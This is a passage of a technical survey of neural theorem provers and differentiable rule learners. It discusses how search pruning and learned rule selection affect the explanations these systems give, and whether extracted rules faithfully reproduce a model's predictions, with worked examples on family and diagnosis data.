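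With the same embeddings and rules, a model that searches fewer proofs can't find a higher-scoring one. It can still rank statements better if pruning lowers the scores of false statements more than those of true ones. But the two models in the table were also trained separately, with different settings, and the original NTP's results varied a lot between runs. On the hardest version of Countries, its standard deviation was 17.6, compared with 4.8 for the Greedy NTP. Because these benchmarks compare two trained models, they don't measure how often pruning discards the best proof.

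There is some evidence that pruning rules makes training harder. In the CLUTRR puzzles, a model has to work out how two people are related from a chain of other family relationships. Minervini and colleagues gave a Greedy NTP 32 rules for these puzzles and let it keep 5, 7, 9 or 11 of them at a time. Even after careful tuning, it couldn't match the nearly perfect accuracy on the training data that their newer Conditional Theorem Provers reached in fewer than 300 iterations. They suspect that selecting rules by head similarity is the cause, because a rule outside the top *k* gets no gradient. In the livesIn example, training on the true statement would push rule A's proof toward a higher score and leave B unchanged. This makes the winner-takes-all problem worse, since B is dropped before its proof can be scored.

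They offer this only as a possible explanation, and the two kinds of prover differ in more than how they select rules. Limiting the facts appears to do less harm in training, at least on small datasets, where de Jong and Sha found that removing the limit didn't help the ordinary NTP learn rules.

### Does the search find valid proofs when they exist?

The Greedy NTP's designers maintain that a search limited to the closest facts and rules still finds the high-scoring proofs. Their evidence is indirect. They observed that the closest rule heads tend to lead to high-scoring proofs, and present good benchmark results and readable proofs, such as the ones about Congo and Texas. A list of proofs that the search found can't show how many it missed. The printed WordNet proofs are also an easy case, because they use rules that reverse the order of X and Y. These rules have no third variable, so choosing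 the nearest fact for the body gives the same best match as checking every fact.

Taken literally, the claim is false for small limits, even for proofs that Prolog would accept. Suppose the knowledge base contains fatherOf(ABE, HERB) and fatherOf(ABE, HOMER). Both match the goal fatherOf(ABE, Z) perfectly, so a prover that keeps only one fact may keep the one about Herb and miss a proof through Homer with a score of 1. Prolog would try Herb, fail, and go back to try Homer. To be sure of finding such a proof, the Greedy NTP must keep at least as many facts as match the goal equally well. For a country with nine neighbours, that means keeping at least nine facts.

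Rules can tie too. One rule may use fatherOf to conclude that a father's father or mother's father is a grandparent, and another of the same shape may use motherOf. Both rules have the head grandparentOf, so they match a grandparentOf query equally well. If the prover keeps only the first, it has no proper rule for Mona, although the model has learned one.

A direct test would be to run one trained model on the same queries with and without pruning and count how often the best proof changes. The full search is feasible on a knowledge base as small as Nations.

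### Reading a proof from a pruned search

The displayed proof is still faithful to what the model computed. Its score is a lower bound on the score a full search would find, so a high score needs no caveat about the facts and rules left out.

A low score can mislead because the search may have missed a better proof. In the livesIn example, a better proof was available but never tried. The 0.30 therefore looks like a judgment that Moe probably doesn't live in the USA, and the printed proof, which treats a workplace as a birthplace, seems to confirm that there was no better one. Rankings have the same weakness, since one candidate may rank below another only because the search missed its best proof. If the printout includes a runner-up, that is only the second-best proof among those examined.

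The simplest check is to repeat the query with larger limits, leaving the embeddings unchanged:

1. Rebuild the index from the final embeddings or, if the knowledge base is small enough, compare each goal with every fact.
2. Double the number of facts that the prover keeps, and see whether the score or the proof changes.
3. Go back to the original number of facts and double the number of rules instead. Then double both together, since a proof may need an additional rule and an additional fact.

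If a larger search finds a new proof with a higher score, the first explanation reflected the limits of the smaller search. A lower score means there was an error in the index, because a larger exact search includes everything in the smaller one.

An unchanged result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the missing proof may need still larger limits. The prover can settle the matter by recording the highest score among the branches it discards. As Weber and colleagues exploit in their own search, no proof can score higher than the branch it grows from. If the search found a proof with score $s$ and the best discarded branch had score $b$, then

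$$s \;\le\; \text{full-search score} \;\le\; \max(s, b)$$

| Query | Kept | Score found | Best discarded branch | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| livesIn(MOE, USA) | one rule | 0.30 | 0.80 | between 0.30 and 0.80 |
| livesIn(MOE, USA) | two rules | 0.80 | none | 0.80 |
| grandfatherOf(ABE, BART) | one fact | 0.20 | 0.90 | between 0.20 and 0.90 |
| grandfatherOf(ABE, BART) | two facts | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

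Once $b$ is no higher than $s$, the score is exact and the search can stop. To get $b$ for the facts, the prover only has to ask the index for one more neighbour than it intends to keep. (With an approximate index, the bound is approximate as well.)

A proof that appears only with larger limits may be one that training never corrected. Training lowers the score of a false statement by adjusting the best proof that the search examined. If the search always kept only the closest fact, a bad proof through the second-closest fact may never have been adjusted and can still have a high score. Larger limits can therefore reveal bad proofs of false statements as well as good proofs of true ones, so the reader has to check the rule, the facts and each soft match in the new proof before preferring it to the old one.

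## Provers that learn which proofs to try

The Greedy NTP selects rules by how closely their heads match the goal, and in the livesIn example this made it discard the only rule with good evidence. Later provers use a neural network, trained on data, to choose rules that lead to better proofs or answers.

### Generating rules for each goal

In 2020 Minervini and colleagues introduced the Conditional Theorem Prover (CTP). When the prover reaches a goal, a module called `select` generates a few rules for that goal, and the prover tries only those instead of searching a fixed list. The rest works as in an NTP.

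For the query grandpaOf(ABE, BART), a generator takes the embedding of grandpaOf and computes three vectors, one for the head of a rule and two for its body. The designer fixes the positions of the variables in advance, as in a template. If the three vectors land on grandpaOf, fatherOf and parentOf, the generated rule is

```
grandpaOf(X, Y) :- fatherOf(X, Z), parentOf(Z, Y)
```

The prover then has to prove fatherOf(ABE, Z) and parentOf(Z, BART). It can match them with facts or, if the depth limit allows, send them back to `select` for more rules.

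The original NTP proved the same query through R1, which is about grandfatherOf, so its proof included a soft match between grandpaOf and grandfatherOf, with a similarity of 0.90. A CTP can generate a rule head that matches any goal exactly, in which case the same argument scores 1 and contains no soft match. The argument still depends on the assumption that a grandpa is a parent's father, but that assumption is now in the generator, which computed fatherOf and parentOf from grandpaOf. A reader who judges a CTP's proof by its lowest similarity will miss this assumption.

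### Three kinds of generator

Minervini and colleagues tried three generators. Each computes the vector for position $i$ of the rule from the embedding $x$ of the goal's predicate. (Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1.)

| Generator | Vector for position $i$ | What a reader can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $W_i x + b_i$ | The rule generated for each known predicate |
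| Attention | $\sum_p \alpha_{i,p}\,\theta_p$, with $\alpha_i=\text{softmax}(W_i x)$ | The same, plus the weight of each known predicate $p$ |
| Memory | $\sum_j \alpha_j M_{i,j}$, with $\alpha=\text{softmax}(W x)$ | The stored rules $j$, plus the weight of each |

With embeddings of 50 numbers, one linear generator for a rule with a two-part body has 7,650 parameters, none of which belongs to a particular rule. A reader can still extract rules by feeding in each known predicate and decoding the three outputs. The outputs don't depend on the constants, so this produces every rule the generator can use on a query. The list doesn't cover later goals in a proof, because the generator itself produces their predicate vectors, which may lie between those of known predicates.

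The attention generator builds each vector as a weighted average of the vectors of known predicates, as one version of the Greedy NTP does, so the weights show how much each predicate contributed.

They proposed the memory generator specifically because rules are hard to read from the parameters of a black-box network. It stores a set of rules as vectors, and the network only decides how much weight each stored rule gets. However, the prover uses the weighted average, which may differ from every rule in the memory. Suppose the memory holds these two rules and each gets a weight of 0.5:

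```
M1  grandparentOf(X, Y) :- fatherOf(X, Z), fatherOf(Z, Y)
M2  grandparentOf(X, Y) :- motherOf(X, Z), motherOf(Z, Y)
```

Both body vectors of the averaged rule lie halfway between fatherOf and motherOf. If these two predicates have a similarity of 0.62 under the original NTP's formula, the halfway vector has a similarity of 0.79 to each. Mona is Homer's mother and Homer is Bart's father, so the averaged rule gives Mona a score of 0.79 as Bart's grandparent, while M1 or M2 alone would give her 0.62. The model in effect has a rule about fathers' mothers that isn't stored in its memory. An explanation from this generator therefore has to include the weights as well as the stored rules, unless one weight is close to 1.

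### Family puzzles with longer chains

The main test of CTPs was CLUTRR, the puzzles about chains of family relationships. A prover can solve one by trying to prove each possible answer. Models train on chains of two or three steps, or two to four, and are then tested on chains of up to ten. In *CLUTRR* (2019), the paper that introduced the puzzles, every model's accuracy fell steadily as the chains grew.

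Minervini and colleagues plotted their results as charts. *R5* (2022), which describes a rival system, prints the numbers:

| Model | Trained on 2–3, tested on 4 | Trained on 2–3, tested on 10 | Trained on 2–4, tested on 5 | Trained on 2–4, tested on 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTP, linear | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| CTP, attention | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| CTP, memory | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
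| Greedy NTP | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| LSTM (reads the chain as a sequence) | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Convolutional network (likewise) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The memory generator lowers accuracy by at most 0.05 here, a modest loss given that a person can look up its rules. The decoded rules that Minervini and colleagues describe are sensible: a child's child is a grandchild, and the child of one's significant other is one's own child.

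After training on two to four steps, the convolutional network, which has no rules, solved ten-step puzzles slightly more often than two of the three CTPs. Success on long chains is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons with rules. The CTPs clearly lead only after training on two and three steps.

The Greedy NTP had trouble even with the training data. Minervini and colleagues suspect the cause is that it selects rules by head similarity, which they compare to a "hard attention mask", a mechanism known to be difficult to train. A generator can instead change its rule gradually. The Greedy NTP's results also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.32 on the ten-step puzzles in the last column, against 0.09 or less for the CTPs.

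A CTP can learn most of the right rules and still give many wrong answers. *R5* tested CTPs on ten artificial worlds from GraphLog, a benchmark that includes the true rules of each world. The CTPs recovered between 70% and 95% of the rules but answered only 51% to 79% of the questions correctly. In the world where they recovered 95% of the rules, they answered 58% of the questions correctly.

### Two rules instead of sixty

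On Nations, Rocktäschel and Riedel's NTP had to try sixty rules for every goal. The CTP generated two and reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.709, compared with 0.658 for the Greedy NTP. On Kinship and UMLS, the CTP scored about the same as the better version of the Greedy NTP.

With two rules per goal, the CTP can use up to 112 rules on queries alone, because each of its two generators produces a rule for each of the 56 predicates in Nations. The search is thirty times smaller, but someone who wants to check all the rules has nearly twice as many to read.

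Minervini and colleagues write that CTPs could explain each of their predictions on Nations, and quote four rules as examples. Their table of results lists four different ones:

| Quoted in the text | Listed in the table of results |
|---|---|
| commonbloc1(X, Y) :- relngo(Y, X) | tourism3(X, Y) :- eemigrants(Y, X) |
| timesincewar(X, Y) :- independence(X, Y) | independence(X, Y) :- commonbloc0(Y, X) |
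| unweightedunvote(X, Y) :- relngo(X, Y) | relngo(X, Y) :- timesinceally(Y, X) |
| ngo(X, Y) :- independence(Y, X) | relstudents(X, Y) :- relexportbooks(X, Y) |

The Greedy NTP paper had already printed the four rules on the left for Nations, in the same order. Nations allows more than 6,000 rules of this simple shape, so two models might learn one rule in common but are unlikely to produce the same list of four. The researchers almost certainly carried these rules over from the earlier paper, so only the rules on the right are evidence of what a CTP learned.

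### Choosing among generators on a budget

A generator produces one rule per predicate, which is too few when a relation can arise in several ways. Morris and colleagues give the example of a sister, who can be a father's daughter or a sister's sister. They say CLUTRR needs five generators. In their tests, average accuracy on ten-step puzzles rose from 43% with one generator to 75% with five and 78% with eight. But each additional generator multiplies the work at every level of the proof, and their slowest evaluation, with five generators and a depth of five, took 16.7 hours.

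The Adaptive Conditional Theorem Prover (ACTP) first trains all its generators, then trains a small network with 30 hidden units to choose a subset of them for each goal. The network receives the embeddings of the goal's predicate and both constants, and gives each generator a probability. The prover then draws a fixed number of generators according to these probabilities. The reward for choosing a generator is the score of the best proof found through it, and training makes rewarding choices more likely. With two-part rules and a depth of four, using three generators instead of five cuts the number of subgoals from about 10,000 to about 1,300.

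Morris and colleagues tried four combinations and compared them with ordinary CTPs on nine test sets, with chains of two to ten steps:

| Generators trained | Generators used per goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | More accurate than a CTP with three generators on 8 of 9 test sets |
| 5 | 2 | Less accurate than the CTP baseline on all 9 |
| 8 | 3 | No improvement overall, and less accurate than 5 choose 3 on all 9 |
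| 8 | 2 | Less accurate than the CTP baseline on all 9 |

In the successful case, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 86.1% on seven-step puzzles and from 67.1% to 69.7% on ten-step ones. The improvement was statistically significant on three of the nine sets. Choosing a single generator was almost impossible in early experiments. An ACTP that picks three of eight generators ran faster than a CTP with eight, but slower than a CTP with three because choosing generators takes time.

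In a separate experiment, Morris and colleagues tested how much the choice of generators matters by training five and then using fixed sets of three, picked at random. The worst sets averaged 17% accuracy and the best 51%. On ten-step puzzles the random sets averaged 30%, while the learned choice of three reached 70%. The comparison is rough, because for the 70% figure they also selected the best of several trained models. The rules came from the same kind of training in both cases, so much of the accuracy seems to come from the network that chooses among them.

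### Proving as a sequence of decisions

*DeepProofLog* describes a prover in which a neural network guides every step. The user supplies the rules, and names have to match exactly, as in Prolog, so a finished proof is a valid deduction from the rules and facts.

The learned part is the choice of the next step. At any point the prover has a list $G$ of goals left to prove, and each rule or fact that fits the first goal leads to a new list $G'$. The network computes an embedding $e$ for each list and turns their products into probabilities:

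$$p(G'\mid G)=\frac{\exp(e_G\cdot e_{G'})}{\sum_{H}\exp(e_G\cdot e_{H})}$$

The sum covers all the lists that the prover could reach in one step, and the prover can also give up. A proof's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and a query's score is the sum of the probabilities of all its proofs. The score is the chance that a prover making these random choices would complete a proof.

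This makes proving a *Markov decision process*, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a sequence of decisions from rewards. The reward is +1 for proving a true statement, −1 for proving a false one, and 0 for giving up. An ACTP's network gets its reward from the proof score, so it learns to find the proofs that the full search would score highest. DeepProofLog's network instead learns to complete proofs of true statements and abandon proofs of false ones.

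The difference matters for explanation, as a small example adapted from the paper shows:

```
locatedIn(X, Y) :- neighborOf(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y)
neighborOf(ITALY, FRANCE)     locatedIn(FRANCE, EUROPE)
neighborOf(TURKEY, GREECE)    locatedIn(GREECE, EUROPE)
```

The paper treats "Italy is in Europe" as true and "Turkey is in Europe" as false. Both statements can be proved with the same rule, that a country is in Europe if it has a neighbour there. Suppose the network applies this rule with probability 0.9 for Italy and 0.1 for Turkey, stops otherwise, and takes all later steps with certainty. The scores are then 0.9 and 0.1. Neither proof explains this difference, because it comes entirely from whether the network continues or stops.

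*DeepProofLog* proves that, given large enough embeddings, the model can approximate any assignment of probabilities to proofs. So although the rules determine which statements can be proved, the network can give each provable statement almost any score.

### What DeepProofLog gains in scale

In one test, DeepProofLog had to add two long numbers given as images of handwritten digits, and learn to read the digits from the sums alone. No earlier system in the comparison could train on 100-digit numbers within 24 hours. DeepProofLog did so in under two hours and got 38% of the sums exactly right. With 500-digit numbers it got 6% right, whereas a program that reads 99.07% of digits correctly would get only 0.009%.

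These results come from an exact version that computes the probability of every intermediate state. It scales because addition with carrying has few such states per digit. The version that learns by sampling proofs reached 77% accuracy on 15-digit numbers but got no sums right for numbers of 100 or more digits.

Learned search is more successful on knowledge bases, where there are too many states to list. On the test set of Family, a dataset of family relationships, DeepProofLog needed 12,334 evaluations of rules and facts, while a method that systematically fills in the variables needed 181,095 at a depth of 3. In one proof, DeepProofLog infers that person 2266 is the uncle of person 2252 because 2266 is a known uncle of 2262, who is the sister of 2260, who is the brother of 2252. The argument is good, but the proof doesn't show whether a shorter one was available.

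A proof accompanies each of these decisions, so the paper calls them "fully interpretable," but the proof can hardly be the full explanation of why one candidate ranks above another. The model starts from the output of RotatE, a link predictor that uses no proofs, and learns an adjustment to it. On Family, the adjustment raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.968 to 0.986. On WN18RR, the increase was only from 0.833 to 0.834 in a single run, so RotatE alone would have ranked the WordNet answers about as well.

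### How much of the answer comes from the selector

Some text classifiers are a close parallel. They have a selector that picks a few words from a text and a second network that classifies the text from those words alone. Designers often present the selected words as the explanation. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that the selector can make the decision itself. It could pick the first word of a positive review and the first two words of a negative one, so that the second network would only have to count them. A subtler selector could classify the review first and then pick the three words that best support that classification, and those words would look entirely reasonable as an explanation.

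They also tested two such models by replacing one word in a sentence with a synonym. Even when the prediction stayed the same, the selected words changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for the other. Graduate students who knew machine learning could not predict these changes better than chance.

A theorem prover restricts its selector more than this, since the prover still has to find facts that satisfy the chosen rule. How far the selector can influence the answer depends on what information it receives and what it controls:

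| Prover | What the selector receives | What it can do to a score |
|---|---|---|
| CTP | The goal's predicate | Write the rules, but the same ones for every pair of constants |
| ACTP | The predicate and both constants | Lower the score, by leaving out a rule that would have worked |
| DeepProofLog | All the remaining goals and each possible next list | Raise or lower the score of anything provable |

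A CTP's generator can't determine in advance that Abe is Bart's grandpa, because its input doesn't include Abe or Bart. An ACTP's network could learn to leave out the useful rule for particular people, though its reward doesn't encourage this. DeepProofLog's network is trained to make such distinctions, so its proofs reveal the least about why a score is high or low.

*R5* provides a more direct measurement, in a system that also learns explicit rules. R5 solves a chain of relationships by repeatedly combining two neighbouring relations into one, and a network decides which pair to combine next. The order matters because some combinations are ambiguous. In "mother's daughter's son", combining the first two relations gives a sister (if the daughter is someone else), and a sister's son is a nephew. Combining the last two first gives a mother's grandson, who could be a nephew or a son. When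 the researchers left this network untrained, R5 still recovered all the true rules in one GraphLog world, but its accuracy fell from 76% to 50%. In another, it recovered 90% of the rules with or without training the network, but accuracy fell from 69% to 41% without it. A reader could not have told the two versions apart from the list of rules alone.

Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, find the same imbalance in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical proofs. Lean can check its proofs, but the system can't explain why it proposed a particular lemma. This matters little in mathematics, because a valid proof establishes its theorem however someone found it. Explanations matter more when a prover scores uncertain statements. Turkey's proof is as valid as Italy's, and the user wants to know why the model gives only one of them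 a high score.

The method in *DPNL* can stop searching early and still report guaranteed limits on the exact probability, so the user knows how much the skipped part of the search could change the answer. For example, if it has found that combinations of facts with a total probability of 0.70 make a statement true, and others with a total of 0.20 make it false, the statement's probability lies between 0.70 and 0.80. The search order affects how quickly these limits narrow but not whether they are correct, so a learned network could choose the order without users having to trust the network.

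For an ACTP, the bound from the best discarded branch is little help, since an unused generator can nearly always produce a head that matches the goal. The practical check is to rerun the query with all the generators. If the score or the proof changes, the first explanation depended on the selector's choice. For a CTP, the printout should include the rules from every generator, along with any weights. For DeepProofLog, it should give the probability of each step, the probability of giving up at that point, and the score that RotatE contributed.

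## Checking whether extracted rules reproduce the model's predictions

A proof path explains one answer. Someone approving a model for hospital use also needs to know what it will predict from new facts. They could work this out from a list of the model's rules, if the rules give the same answers as the model. Researchers have studied when this holds for Neural-LP and DRUM, two relatives of the NTP.

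### Adding up paths

Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, introduced Neural-LP. It learns chain rules, in which each condition starts where the last one ended:

```
diagnose(X, Y) :- contact(X, Z), diagnose(Z, Y)
```

This rule means that X has disease Y if X has been in contact with someone who has it. Neural-LP has no soft matches. Instead, it learns a weight for every predicate at each position in the body, and multiplies these weights to get the weight of a rule. (Further weights control the rule's length.) The score of a possible fact $h(a,b)$ is a sum over all chain rules $r$ with the head $h$, up to a maximum length:

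$$\text{score}(h(a,b))=\sum_r w_r\,n_r(a,b)$$

Here $w_r$ is the rule's weight and $n_r(a,b)$ is the number of paths through the facts that satisfy its body. If Alice has met three flu patients, the rule above counts three times towards diagnose(ALICE, FLU). This happens because Yang and colleagues store each predicate as a matrix of zeros and ones and chain predicates by multiplying the matrices, which adds up the paths. Their description of the score as the sum of the confidences of the rules that imply the answer makes it sound as if each rule counted once.

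To print the rules, their program multiplies out the weights for every sequence of predicates and reports each product as the rule's confidence.

Having only one set of weights per position causes a problem. Suppose the model needs two rules for sons:

```
son(X, Y) :- brother(X, Z), son(Z, Y)
son(X, Y) :- son(X, Z), husband(Z, Y)
```

To learn both that a son's brother is a son and that a husband's son is a son, a model with one set of weights per position has to put weight on brother and son in the first position, and on son and husband in the second. If all four weights are 0.5, both rules get a confidence of 0.25, but so do the two other combinations, which wrongly make the husband's brother and a son's son into sons. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) prove in *DRUM* that if such a model learns two rules of the maximum length that differ in several positions, it must also learn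 intermediate rules, each with a confidence at least as high as the lower of the two. DRUM therefore adds up the scores of several sub-models, each with its own weights, so that one can learn the first rule and another the second.

### Sound and complete

Both systems predict a fact if its score exceeds a prediction threshold $\beta$. A model $M$ therefore turns any dataset $D$, meaning any set of facts, into a set of predicted facts $T_M(D)$. A rule set $R$ does the same, since applying each rule once to $D$ yields a set of derived facts $T_R(D)$. The rule set is

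- *sound* for the model if $T_R(D)\subseteq T_M(D)$ for every dataset $D$, so that the rules derive only what the model predicts;
- *complete* for the model if $T_M(D)\subseteq T_R(D)$ for every dataset $D$, so that the rules derive everything the model predicts.

*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a patient, Alice. She has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and she has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The model predicts that Alice has flu. A rule that diagnoses every disease a symptom might indicate is unsound, because it also gives Alice tuberculosis, which the model doesn't predict. A rule set that doesn't derive Alice's flu is incomplete and leaves the prediction unexplained.

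Wang and colleagues call a rule set "faithful" if it is both sound and complete. This differs from faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense because it compares only outputs, and rules could reproduce every answer through reasoning that differs from the model's. The definition is still strict, since the outputs must agree on every possible dataset. A sound rule can also be false about the world if the model makes the same mistake.

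### One flu patient or two

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, proved that the rules extracted from Neural-LP can be both unsound and incomplete. Wang and colleagues extended the analysis to DRUM. The usual extraction method gives each rule a score and keeps the rules that score above an extraction threshold $\gamma$. For DRUM, the score is

$$\alpha_r=\max_{\text{paddings}}\ \sum_{i}\ \prod_{j} a_{i,j}$$

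where $a_{i,j}$ is the weight that sub-model $i$ gives to the rule's predicate at position $j$. A rule shorter than the maximum length has to be padded with a dummy predicate that relates everything to itself, and the formula takes the best way of doing so.

In the main example, a DRUM model has one sub-model and a prediction threshold of 1.5. The sub-model gives a weight of 1 to contact in the first position and a weight of 1 to diagnose in the second. The contact rule therefore scores 1, and each flu patient Alice has met adds 1 to her score for flu.

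| Flu patients Alice has met | Model predicts flu | Rules extracted at γ = 1.5 | Rules extracted at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 | no | no | **yes** |
| 2 | yes | **no** | yes |

With the higher extraction threshold, the program prints no rule, so no rule reproduces the model's flu prediction after contact with two patients. With the lower threshold, it prints the contact rule, which diagnoses flu after contact with just one patient.

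Wang and colleagues prove that the extracted rules are always sound if $\gamma\ge\beta$. No term in the model's sum is negative, so a single path that satisfies a rule raises the score to at least $\alpha_r$, which is above $\beta$ for every extracted rule.

No choice of threshold guarantees completeness. In fact, some DRUM models match no set of rules in Datalog, a rule language used in databases whose rules look like those above. One might try to require two patients by writing the conditions twice:

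```
diagnose(X, Y) :- contact(X, V), contact(X, W),
                  diagnose(V, Y), diagnose(W, Y)
```

But V and W can both stand for Bob. The proof shows that a more elaborate rule wouldn't help. Suppose some rule set derives Alice's flu from her contact with Bob and Carol, and doesn't mention Carol by name. If we replace Carol with Bob in all the facts, every fact the rules used is still there under its new name. The rules therefore still derive Alice's flu, now from Bob alone, but the model doesn't predict it.

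Besides counting, rules also go missing because the model adds the weights of different rules. For example, if the rule about symptoms and the rule about contacts each have a weight of 0.8 and the prediction threshold is 1, neither rule reaches the threshold alone, so neither appears in the list. But the model still predicts flu for Alice because she has both a fever and a sick friend. Datalog can express that combination as one longer rule, but the usual method prints only single chains.

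Padding can also cause the extraction to miss rules. Suppose the maximum length is 2 and the model gives weights of 0.5 to a reversed husband predicate and 0.5 to the dummy in both positions. The rule wife(X, Y) :- husband(Y, X) can then be padded at either end, and each version contributes 0.25. The model adds these to get 0.5, but the extraction score takes their maximum, 0.25. If both thresholds are 0.4, the model uses this correct rule for every married couple, but the program doesn't print it.

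### How much the printed rules leave out

Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural-LP on twelve datasets, four each from WordNet, Freebase (general knowledge) and NELL (facts collected from the web). They set the extraction threshold equal to the prediction threshold, which gives the largest rule set that is guaranteed to be sound. The rules often derived less than 3% of the model's predicted facts on Freebase and NELL, and typically 5% to 30% on WordNet.

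One cause is that confidences are products of many small numbers. With rules of up to three conditions, a confidence is the product of seven weights, each usually below 0.5. Seven factors of 0.5 give only 0.008, so few rules remain once the threshold reaches 0.01. The model can still exceed the threshold by adding up many such rules and paths.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with DRUM at four thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.1. The extracted rules derived less than 7% of the model's predictions in all 48 cases, and none in five of them.

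Two computer science students had nevertheless rated DRUM's rules highly. Sadeghian and colleagues gave them lists of rules learned from the Family dataset, in order of confidence, and asked them to mark the first rule they considered wrong. The students didn't know which system had produced which list.

| Rules for | Correct rules before the first error, Neural-LP | The same, DRUM |
|---|---|---|
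| father | 2 | 5 |
| sister | 3 | 10 |
| uncle | 6 | 6 |

This is evidence that the rules are plausible. The students judged whether the rules were true of families, not whether the model used them, so a list of rules can do well on this test while omitting most of what the model does. An accurate description of the model can also score badly. For example, one of Neural-LP's top rules infers that a brother is a son. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute its high confidence to a predicate it shares with the best rule. The students would rightly call this rule wrong, but the model does add the rule's weight to the score.

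### Rules that count

Datalog can express the flu model if its rules can also require two variables to stand for different things. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that extracts such rules from any DRUM model and prove that the result is sound and complete. For the flu example, it returns only the earlier two-contact rule, with the condition V ≠ W added. The algorithm only has to count a rule's matches up to a limit, because enough matches exceed the threshold by themselves. With a weight of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, that limit is two.

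The difficulty is the number of combinations. Family has 12 predicates, each of which can appear in either direction, giving 24 possible bodies with one condition and 576 with two. The algorithm has to consider every combination of counts for these 600 bodies. Even if each count could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 181 digits.

A faster algorithm explains the predictions on one fixed dataset. For every fact the model predicts, it finds all paths between the fact's two constants and turns them into a rule with the necessary counts. The resulting rules are sound for the model on any data, and on the given dataset they derive exactly what the model predicts. The algorithm took less than three minutes on each benchmark. But the rules can miss predictions if the data change, and their bodies can be very long. One small NELL dataset contained up to 1.5 million paths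 of three steps or fewer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rules with so many conditions may be hard to interpret.

### Models that can't count

The alternative is to change the model so that ordinary rules can describe it. Tena Cucala and colleagues replaced every sum in Neural-LP with a maximum. In the resulting model, max-Neural-LP, a prediction depends only on the best rule, not on the number of paths. For this model, the original extraction method is sound and complete if the two thresholds are equal.

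The change hurt performance surprisingly little. The F1 score combines the share of predictions that are true with the share of true facts that the model finds. On this measure, max-Neural-LP did better than Neural-LP on eleven of the twelve datasets and 0.2 points worse on the other. However, it had a slightly smaller area under the precision-recall curve on all four WordNet datasets.

Wang and colleagues made two variants of DRUM. SMDRUM counts several paths for the same rule as one but still adds up the sub-models' scores, so it can combine different kinds of evidence. MMDRUM also counts those paths as one, but it takes the maximum of the sub-models' scores instead of adding them, so it bases each prediction on a single chain. It can't learn, for instance, that people are citizens of a country if they were born there *and* live there.

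Extracting rules from MMDRUM only requires listing the chains that score above the prediction threshold, which took at most about ten seconds per dataset. SMDRUM also has a sound and complete set of ordinary rules, but with three sub-models and rules of up to three conditions, extraction from the smallest Freebase dataset hadn't finished after three hours.

The table gives the F1 scores, out of 100, where the restrictions made the most difference, and for Family.

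| Dataset | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, version 1 | 74.8 | 71.0 | 68.4 |
| WN18RR, version 2 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| WN18RR, version 3 | 43.4 | 37.3 | 33.1 |
| WN18RR, version 4 | 72.9 | 67.3 | 63.4 |
| NELL-995, version 1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

On the other seven datasets, the three models were within about two points of one another. On WordNet, the restricted models lost precision. In version 3, 99.4% of DRUM's positive answers were correct, compared with only 37.0% of MMDRUM's, although both models found a little under a third of the true facts. A single path is probably weak evidence in this data, and DRUM could require more than one. The same restriction could lower Neural-LP's scores less, since its F1 scores on WordNet were already below 17.

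In return for the lower accuracy, the reader gets a list that can be used to find the model's mistakes. One of MMDRUM's highest-scoring rules for Family, at 0.999, is

```
brother(X, Y) :- brother(X, Z), brother(Z, Y)
```

The rule is wrong, though it looks correct, because X and Y can be the same person. If Bob and Tom are brothers, it implies that Bob is his own brother. Because the rule is sound for the model, we know without running the model that it must predict this too.

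One can also start from the rules and build a network to match them. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (Mejri, 2026) gives a formula that turns any set of if-then rules without variables into the parameters of a differentiable network. The network derives exactly what the rules do if it runs for enough steps, but not too many. Each step also slightly raises the value of every unproved statement, so eventually everything would count as true. With at most ten rules per conclusion, this takes more than 300,000 steps. The network made no errors in 2,000 tests. However, the guarantee covers only parameters set by the formula, which training may not find.

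### Extraction from GLIDR

Removing the counting doesn't solve every problem. *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025), a more recent rule learner, extends this family of models to rules whose conditions can branch and form loops. It is designed to keep its internal values between 0 and 1, partly to prevent counting. But during training, each position in a rule holds a mixture of predicates, which extraction still has to reduce to names.

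Their method takes the most probable predicates until these cover 25% of the probability, and joins them with "or" if there are several. A predicate with a probability of 0.3 is therefore printed alone, although the other 0.7 also influenced the model. This is one of the rules they extracted from Family:

```
niece(X, Y) :- niece(X, Z), (aunt(Y, X) or uncle(Y, X)), brother(Y, Z)
```

The last condition requires Y to be a man, so "aunt(Y, X) or" has no effect, and the rule never finds an aunt's niece. Johnson and colleagues interpret the rule as a compromise between a rule for uncles and a rule for aunts.

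The extracted rules ranked the right answer first less often than the trained model did: 68.4% of the time against 93.2% on Family, 61.7% against 73.5% on Kinship, and 71.2% against 87.8% on UMLS. On Family, the rules and the model must therefore have given different top answers to at least about a quarter of the queries. Johnson and colleagues tried other ways of choosing the names, but none worked best for every rule. Extraction is still an active research problem, and *ANDRE* (2026) reports significantly better extracted rules than earlier differentiable systems, including on noisy data.

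### What carries over to NTPs

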